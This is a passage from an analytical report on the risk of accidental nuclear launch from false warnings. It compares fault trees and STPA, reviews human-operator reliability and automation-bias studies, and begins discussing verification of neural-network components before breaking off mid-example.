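| 90 percent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
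| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

A mean of 0.02 per year corresponds to one mistaken launch every 50 years, and a median of 0.009 corresponds to one about every 110 years. The mean is higher because a minority of runs gave very high risks. The top of the 90 percent range is 350 times the bottom, or 5,000 times the bottom in the crisis-only version.

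About half of the mean risk comes from crises, although they take up only about 14 hours a year on the model's average values. Terrorism contributes little. Terrorist attacks reach the highest conference at a median rate of 0.0006 a year, compared with 0.01 for ordinary false alarms.

That 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the median launch probability of 0.009. If both are right, leaders would apparently launch almost every time a false alarm reached them, yet the model's launch probabilities average between a third and a half. In the crisis-only version, both medians are 0.003. Rounding may explain part of this, but one of the tables may also be mislabeled.

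### Moving submarines and lowering alert

The first proposal is that each country keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. If both countries do this, the median risk in the crisis-only version falls tenfold. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that half of all alarms look like submarine launches. With the most likely decision times, even if only one in 20 did, such alarms would still make up about 85 percent of the unresolved alarms in a crisis.

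The benefit requires each country to believe that the other's submarines are far away. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country could also exploit such an agreement by secretly moving its submarines close for a surprise attack.

The second proposal, from Podvig, is for both countries to lower their alert some of the time without letting the other detect when. The model assumes that a false alarm during those periods cannot lead to a launch. Its result, that the risk falls by about half if both countries spend half the time at lower alert, follows directly from that assumption. The model also leaves out the danger that one side might learn to detect when the other's forces were at lower alert.

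### How far to trust the estimate

The quiet-time half of the estimate depends surprisingly little on how many false alarms occur. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues give each possible probability p the weight

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

This comes from starting with a flat prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updating it on n cases without the event. The average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2).

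In a rough calculation with average values, the number of alarms almost cancels out, and the estimated risk depends mostly on the length of the record. At the American rate, the two countries together would have about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or 63 in the 37 years that the model covers. If officers promoted none of them to a missile attack conference, the estimated average chance of promotion is 1/65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65, and then by one third for the decision to launch, gives about 0.009 a year. With twice as many alarms, the chance of promotion would be 1/129, and the result would still be about 0.009. Barrett and colleagues note this effect as a reason why the risk does not fall in proportion to the alarm rate.

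The model treats the Norwegian rocket as the one alarm that reached the equivalent of a missile attack conference, but its formula for promotion is meant for events that have never happened. Counting the rocket as one promotion would roughly double the quiet-time estimate. Podvig, however, doubts that President Yeltsin's briefcase was active that day. If he is right, the history is less alarming, but the model loses its only case of a leader declining to launch, and its average chance of a launch in quiet times rises from one third to one half.

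The model has no data on how often leaders would launch after an alarm in a crisis, so the flat prior sets the average at one half. The crisis risk is roughly proportional to this number. If leaders would really launch after only 1 in 100 such alarms, the mean in the crisis-only version would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0002 a year, a bigger change than either proposed reform would bring.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that Russian procedures resemble American ones. With the most likely values, about 70 percent of the unresolved alarms in a crisis would be Russian, because Russia has almost no time to respond to a launch from a nearby submarine. But Soviet plans in the 1980s normally called for waiting until nuclear explosions had occurred on Soviet territory before retaliating. If Russia still followed that rule, its branch would need another AND gate, and most of its share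 of the risk would disappear. There are also no public figures for Russia's rate of false alarms.

The formula for unresolved alarms may be too optimistic because it implies that an alarm that has puzzled officers for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. Suppose instead that 90 percent of alarms are easy and take 1.5 minutes on average to resolve, while the other 10 percent are hard and take 21.5 minutes. The overall average is still 3.5 minutes, but about 3.9 percent of alarms are unresolved after 20.25 minutes, rather than the 0.3 percent the formula gives.

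The model also treats its inputs as uncorrelated, but a crisis would probably bring more alarms, and a serious enough alarm might start a crisis. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the total could still be too low because the tree leaves out other ways of failing.

### Comparing the models

The quiet-time estimate is far higher than Marsh's estimate for launch under attack. She required two independent false alarms to overlap, which almost never happens by chance. Barrett and colleagues assumed that any serious alarm, whatever its cause, had a small probability of reaching the president. In 1995 the alarm came from radar alone, while the satellites detected no launch from the American missile fields. If that alarm did reach Yeltsin, it did so without the overlap Marsh requires, which favours the higher estimate. If it didn't, no false alarm is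 known to have reached a president, with or without an overlap.

Wallace and colleagues give a figure per crisis, which must be multiplied by the yearly rate of crises before it can be compared with a yearly estimate. If a crisis occurs once every 50 years, and half of crises produce an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, there would be one such alarm every 100 years. That rate is close to the crisis-only mean of 0.01 per year, but launches would be less frequent than these alarms unless leaders launched every time.

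Hellman's 1 percent is also close to the main median of 0.009, though it covers every route to nuclear war, not just false alarms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's earlier work.

The historical record is too short to show which of these numbers is right. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out only a risk above 8 percent a year, at 95 percent confidence. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, there would still be a 47 percent chance of going 37 years without one. They recommend giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number. RAND reported in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method of its own for assessing this risk.

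## Can a false warning arise when every part works as designed?

A false warning can arise even when every part works as designed. In March 1980, American sensors tracked four real Soviet missiles, one of which produced an unusual fan of possible impact points. Officers apparently followed their instructions, and this led to a threat assessment conference about a training exercise. A fault tree can include such a case only if the analyst thinks of it, because there is no broken part to suggest it. The evidence on such accidents comes from case histories and theories of organisations. Most of the evidence on how to find them in advance comes from people who developed or used one particular method.

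The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a simple example. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, explains that sensors on the landing legs gave spurious signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers expected. But the programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and making either more reliable would not have helped.

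A warning system can have the same problem. The radar at Thule measured a real echo from the Moon, and its computers processed the echo as designed. Even two working sensors would not always prevent such an error. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a causal analysis of the American launch decision, points out that a phantom attack could still arise between the sensors and the people who decide whether to launch.

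### Perrow, Sagan and the trouble with safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, in a line quoted by *High reliability organizations* (2019). He thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them as follows:

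- Interactive complexity: parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand.
- Tight coupling: a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to step in.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He put military early warning in this group. However, the accidents he described begin with small failures that combine, so his theory does not quite cover a case like March 1980, when no part is known to have failed.

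He also argued that extra safeguards make a system more complex and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to American nuclear weapons and concluded that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe. In one of his cases, on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. The radar normally tracked satellites, and the Air Force had only just turned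 it toward Cuba as an extra source of warning.

NORAD's line check, a safeguard against dead communication lines, is an even clearer example because it carried the false missile counts in June 1980. Another safeguard, the direct feed from the sensors to SAC, helped officers recognise the error within minutes.

### The case for reliable organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. They credited expertise, close attention to small problems, a willingness to learn, and duplication. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

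Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of June 1980. They wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had correctly evaluated the machines' false information.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that the near-misses in Sagan's book, which Blair called "by far the most carefully researched" study of nuclear weapons safety, could show either how lucky the country was or how well defended the system is. One way to choose between these readings is to ask what stopped each incident. The June 1980 incident was stopped partly by design, through the direct sensor feed, and partly by luck, because the false numbers were random.

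After November 1979, officers became better at spotting test data in the warning system, but the Pentagon's new rule failed to keep such data out.

Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. American officers held nearly 19,000 missile display conferences from 1977 to 1983 without starting a war, which comes close to her standard. But Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would pass, since one can imagine a disaster at any second. Few of the missile display conferences could have led to a launch, so the six that reached threat assessment are a more relevant sample, but six successes are weak evidence of reliability.

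Leveson and colleagues think both camps misjudge the systems they describe. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, which makes the system loosely coupled. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing, because that is nearly always safe. A warning officer has no similarly safe option, since ignoring an alarm is safe only if the alarm is false.

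They also criticise Perrow for treating every system in an industry as equally complex and tightly coupled, when designers can change both properties. The history of early warning supports this criticism. SAC's crews were tightly coupled to a display in June 1980, because a single instruction required the duty officer to alert them upon any indication of attack. Soviet missiles were much more loosely coupled to the satellites in 1983, because Soviet plans called for waiting for nuclear explosions. NORAD later took the missile counts out of its line check, which removed a danger without adding another layer of protection. Sagan's cases are good evidence that safeguards can cause accidents, but they do not show that an accidental war is inevitable.

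### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions before they cause harm. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. SAC's order to alert its bomber crews, as it worked in early 1980, can illustrate them.

The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here, one loss would be the destruction of the bombers on the ground, and another would be a nuclear war started by mistake. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. This example has two:

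- H1: Missiles are approaching, and the bombers are not ready to escape.
- H2: No attack is under way, and the bombers are preparing to take off.

H2 could lead to war if Soviet leaders noticed the preparations during a crisis and expected an attack. The handbook warns against naming a broken part when describing a hazard, because that would narrow the search too early.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. SAC's commanders give the duty officer his instructions, and he gives orders to the crews. He learns about a possible attack from NORAD's display, the direct sensor display and the telephone. From these he forms a belief about what is happening, which STPA calls his process model. The diagram alone can show a weakness, such as that NORAD's staff could not see the warnings they were sending to SAC.

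A system's structure also includes how it is managed. Hart and Goldwater found that SAC managed the sensors, a second command managed the communications, a third managed the post in Cheyenne Mountain, and a fourth developed new equipment. They found no sign that this division of responsibility had contributed to the June alarms, but it worried them.

The third step is to ask how each order could be unsafe.

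| How the alert order can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| SAC does not give it | Missiles are approaching, and the crews stay in their barracks | H1 |
| SAC gives it in the wrong situation | There is no attack, and the crews start their engines | H2 |
| SAC gives it too early, too late or out of order | The order comes too late for the bombers to escape | H1 |
| SAC ends it too soon or keeps it in force too long | The crews leave their aircraft during an attack, or keep the engines running after officers have ruled one out | H1 or H2 |

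The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe order might be given or a safe one might not be carried out. A faulty chip could make the display show missiles that don't exist. But the crews could also start their engines when nothing was faulty, if a simulation reached the display through a connection engineers had built on purpose and the officer obeyed his instruction.

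In the first row, a real attack might follow a series of false numbers, and the officer might dismiss it as more of the same. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with that situation. In the third row, an officer might spend too long comparing NORAD's data with the sensors, a check that SAC required under most conditions after June 1980. This requirement makes H2 less likely but H1 more likely.

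### The missile-defence assessment

In 2005, soon after STPA was invented, the US Missile Defense Agency used it on a working military system, the Ballistic Missile Defense System. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) describe this work in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*. The system joined radars (including upgraded early-warning radars), ships, command software and interceptors from programmes that had mostly developed separately. Each programme had its own safety work, so the agency wanted to know what new dangers connecting them had created. Leveson writes that the main concern was an inadvertent launch.

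The analysts filled in worksheets that took them through the ways each control action could be unsafe. They then searched requirements, designs and test records to see whether the system allowed it. The paper illustrates this with a fictional interceptor system, in which a "fire enable" command lets a launch station accept orders to fire. It describes two ways the command could go out with no threat present and no part broken:

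- The software sends the command only if it is following an active track. But operators can switch off every criterion for declaring a track inactive, so old tracks stay active for ever. One mistaken "weapons free" entry would then enable firing at once.
- Technicians test the system with a simulated interceptor. When the launch station switches back to live missiles, there is a short delay before the fire-control computer finds out. A command meant for the simulator could reach a live launch station during that time.

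Leveson reports a third scenario from the same analysts, in which the commands to enable and disable firing travel on different channels, so a delay could make them arrive in reverse order and leave the station enabled.

The second scenario closely resembles the false alarm of November 1979, which suggests that STPA leads analysts to ask questions relevant to early warning. But Pereira and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how long they worked or how many problems they found. They call the assessment a success, but Pereira was the missile-defence system's safety officer and the other two worked for an engineering company that specialised in such analysis.

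*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot study of service reliability that gives a rough idea of the effort involved. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

### Is it better than a fault tree?

Pereira and colleagues criticize fault-tree analysis for not helping engineers decide which causes to include or when to stop. With STPA, engineers work through a list of questions and stop when they have examined every control action. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found its cause.

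That is a good kind of test, but the claim comes from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at their own workshops. Two recent papers in other fields repeat the contrast, though neither bases it on a head-to-head trial. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), on electric air taxis, reports that STPA can identify requirements that fault trees may miss. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts STPA with methods designed for isolated component failures.

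A fault tree can also include a branch with no broken part, such as "a simulation is running, AND its data have a path to the live display". The main difference between fault tree analysis and STPA is that STPA prompts analysts to look for such combinations.

The most serious criticism is that STPA gives no probabilities. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes hazard analyses that rely on expert judgement from those that rely on probabilistic data, and STPA belongs to the first group. Leveson replies that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so a failure probability for them means little. The handbook also describes STPA as a worst-case method, meant to prevent dangerous behaviour regardless of its likelihood.

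This is a good answer when a repair is cheap and has no drawbacks. It does not help SAC decide how many seconds its officer should spend checking a warning, because each extra second reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm but increases the risk of responding too late to a real attack. To decide that, SAC would need at least a rough estimate of how often false alarms occur and how quickly a real attack would arrive.

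Without probabilities, it is also hard to decide what to repair first. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* reports that an analysis of helicopter operations can produce up to a few thousand requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause. But in nuclear warning, nearly every result would lead to one of the same two or three losses.

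STPA also depends on the analyst, who draws the control structure and imagines the scenarios. The handbook calls its four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but nobody can prove that an analyst has thought of every situation in which an action might be unsafe. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios and check them for gaps, partly to help beginners who get stuck. That should make analysts' results more alike, but it cannot add a connection that the analyst left out of the control structure.

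### What would each method have found before June 1980?

The following comparison is the author's own analysis and benefits from hindsight. It assumes competent analysts with full access to NORAD and SAC in early 1980. The top event of the fault tree is a false attack shown on SAC's display.

| Weakness | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the multiplexer could change a missile count | Probably | Probably, but only as a general cause |
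| No program compared outgoing messages with their source | Probably | Probably |
| NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending | Perhaps | Almost certainly |
| SAC's officer had to alert crews upon any indication of attack | Probably not | Almost certainly |
| Line checks used the format of an attack warning | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The fault tree would have been better at showing that one fault in the multiplexer was enough, and engineers could have estimated how often to expect it. But the tree would have stopped at the display. It would have included the duty officer's instruction only if the analyst had made "crews start their engines without an attack" the top event.

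Analysts using STPA would have reached that instruction first, because they start from the order and ask what the officer believes and why. They would also have asked what he should do when his two displays disagreed.

Either method could easily have missed the line check. Pereira and colleagues advise analysts to leave irrelevant details of messaging protocols off the control diagram, and a routine line test looks irrelevant. Analysts would have found the danger only if they had asked what NORAD's lines carried when there was nothing to report.

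## Can human operators be counted as a safeguard?

After the false alerts of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognized that the machines' data were false. If Hart and Goldwater were right, a safety analysis can treat the officer on duty as another layer of protection. But no public test has measured how often a missile-warning crew judges alarms correctly. The evidence in this section comes from experiments with cadets, students and medical staff, and from inquiries into accidents with other systems.

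### Six out of six

Between 1977 and 1983, six alarms led to threat assessment conferences, and each time the officers correctly concluded that there was no attack. As with a run of successful tests, this record gives only an upper bound of 39 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. Adding successes such as Petrov's does little to improve the estimate, because people remember them for having ended well.

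These cases also test only whether officers can recognise a false alarm. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the display would have had the same perfect record. The two senators recognised this when they asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed erroneous data. They had noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after the officers had decided that the data were false.

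A correct judgement can also come too late. The officers in November 1979 took almost six minutes to agree that the warning was false, about twice the longest decision time Marsh calculated for missiles from a nearby submarine.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

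Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed AI system or human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. They changed it 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most.

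Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But half the advice was correct, so people were often right to change their answers. The study's main statistical model also explained only about 2 percent of the variation in whether people changed their answers, so knowing an officer's background in AI would help little in predicting what that officer would do.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets also did better in practice, getting 77 percent of answers right compared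 with 52 percent for the civilians, who were barely better than guessing. The difference in switching remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the experiment does not show whether military training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would include those rounds.

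People deferred far more often in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a simulated missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Participants could not look at the marking again, whereas a warning officer can telephone a radar site.

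Experience only partly protects operators from accepting a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A warning system that has been reliable for years could create the same kind of trust.

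Other studies have found too little trust. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but explaining its recommendations reduced this distrust. Medical results also vary. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, while 223 dermatologists in an earlier study relied on AI very little.

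Analysts therefore have no single rate of automation bias to apply to a warning crew. The effort of checking seems to matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors if doing so took extra work. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, suggests that it may depend on the task.

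### Watching for something that never happens

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target, but were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, though publication bias may have exaggerated it. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ significantly from novices.

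The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. NORAD's officers were in a similar position, since their conferences always ended without an attack. Demanding more evidence for a rare event is partly sensible, as Bayes' rule shows, but the habit becomes dangerous if it persists in a crisis. The comparison is loose because warning officers respond to alarms rather than searching pictures, and because most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 percent of trials, far more often than attacks occur.

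Research on alarms is closer to the situation of early-warning operators. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that frequent false alarms can make operators respond more slowly or less often, but *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which drivers obeyed collision warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

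Adding a second person is not a sure remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together, which did not help. The only one that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, with practice targets mixed in among the real ones. When all the practice targets were the same letter, the students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Exercises may therefore help a crew recognise the attacks in the script but not different ones.

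Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A warning center cannot safely do the same, because simulated missiles on a live display caused the alarm of November 1979. Exercises on a separate system avoid that danger, but the crew then knows the attack is not real.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a code in the mode used by civil aircraft. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

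The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the recorded data and found that Aegis had worked as designed. The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort new information to fit what they expect. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, because it supplied the correct altitude and code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The large screens did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a smaller display. The people who passed the data to the captain had already misread it, so the correct data did not protect the passengers.

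### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. As Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out, such shootings happened even though human operators were in the loop.

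The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was a missile heading for them and had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal was not getting through, and the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying this type of missile were too broad and the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

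Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to automatic settings. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust the software. It also counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in the period when Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. At that ratio, software that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false missiles for every nine real ones.

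The Vincennes crew gave too little weight to the data on their displays, and the Patriot crew gave too much to the software's classification. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped one crew and made matters worse for the other.

### Hawaii and Minab

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stated that this was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. The state's emergency management agency was holding an unannounced drill during a change of shift, and a supervisor had played a recorded message over the telephone. The message began and ended with "exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". One officer later said he had believed the attack was real, although his colleagues understood it was a drill. He selected the live alert and confirmed his choice when the software prompted him to.

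The Federal Communications Commission investigated and blamed both human error and inadequate safeguards. One person could send an alert to the whole state, and the software did not clearly separate tests from real alerts. The state agency had also not prepared a way to correct a false alert, so the correction took 38 minutes. The confirmation question could catch an accidental click but not a mistaken belief, because the officer who sent the alert also answered the question. The agency later required a second person to approve alerts.

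The causes of a more recent case are still disputed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system the US military was using, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If old intelligence was the cause, an officer who checked the target against the same records would have found nothing wrong.

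### What makes a human check independent

An independent check needs data that the original fault could not have affected. SAC's direct sensor feed met this condition in June 1980, whereas a second officer looking at the same false display would have added little. The officer making the check also has to be able to use the data easily.

Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that nuclear safety reviewers who routinely see an AI's output first may gradually stop forming their own judgement. They may also treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, even when the system could not have detected the problem. In early warning, one officer could assess the raw sensor data before seeing the computer's confidence level, though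 this would take time.

The operator's check has to fit within the decision time. An officer who needs four minutes to reach the radar site by telephone cannot check a warning when the decision is due in three. Training should include false alarms, real attacks, and real attacks that come after false data. Otherwise crews may learn to give the answer instructors usually want.

Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse. SAC's old alert instruction gave its duty officer very little. A legal requirement for human control may provide that authority, but not data, time or training. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who decide how to respond. The officials they consulted agreed, although the senators found little or no formal study of the question.

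### Putting the check into a safety analysis

A fault tree should treat the officer as a part that can fail in two ways. In the tree for a false alarm, the officer's failure to reject a false warning belongs under an AND gate with the fault that caused the warning. In the tree for a miss, the officer's rejection of a real warning belongs under an OR gate. An analysis that includes only the false-alarm tree would show the benefit of a more sceptical officer but omit the greater risk of rejecting a real warning.

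The probability that a human check fails should also depend on the situation. Officers could recognise the random numbers of June 1980 as false more easily than the realistic simulated attack of November 1979. If there is no time for a check, the analyst should set its probability of failure to 1.

When two people make the same check, the analyst has to allow for shared mistakes. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a formula for each of five levels of dependence. Each formula gives the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed, where p is each person's chance of failing when working alone. The last two columns use an invented p of 0.1.

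| Dependence | Formula | Second person fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The formulas are conventions based on judgement, and the analyst has to choose the level of dependence. Two officers reading the same faulty display would be close to complete dependence, so the second would barely reduce the risk. The analyst might justify a low level for officers who have separate sensor data and record their judgements before they talk.

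Since nobody has published p for a warning crew, the analyst should repeat the calculation with a wide range of values, including 1. If the risk is acceptable only when p is small, the military would have to measure it. By the 3/n rule, showing that crews reject fewer than one real attack in 100 would take about 300 realistic simulated attacks without a mistake. Showing that they accept fewer than one false attack in 100 would take another 300 exercises without a mistake, and the crews could not know in advance which kind they were facing.

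## Which of these methods still work when a component is learned?

Testing, reliability statistics and fault trees still work on a learned component, under extra conditions, because they don't depend on how it was built. Static checking doesn't work because there are no written rules to check, though mathematical solvers can replace part of it for small networks. There appear to be no public test results for a learned component of a missile-warning system, so the evidence here comes from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, image and medical classifiers, and laboratory tests of language models.

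### A table squeezed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses seven inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

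A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 if it is not. Engineers call such a node a ReLU. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, none of which a reader can interpret.

A checker like ONCOCIN's would find no conflicts or gaps in a trained network, because a network gives exactly one output for every input. In the 18-case example, 11 cases had no rule. A network trained on the other seven would still give an output for all 18, and nobody could tell from the outputs which 11 cases were missing from its training.

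### How a solver proves something about a network

Earlier tests ran the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give a wrong answer for an input that lies between two it handled correctly. A solver can check a whole range of inputs at once.

A hypothetical network scores an infrared event by its brightness b and speed s, both between 0 and 1. It has two nodes, h₁ = max(0, b + s − 1) and h₂ = max(0, b − s), and the score is 2h₁ − h₂. The software reports a missile if the score exceeds 0.25. Engineers want to prove that the software never reports a missile when the speed is 0.2 or less.

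The solver looks for an input that breaks this requirement. It starts with limits. For a slow object, b + s − 1 is at most 0.2, so h₁ is at most 0.2. Since h₂ cannot be negative, the score is at most 0.4. That is above 0.25, so the limits alone do not settle the matter, and the solver splits the problem in two:

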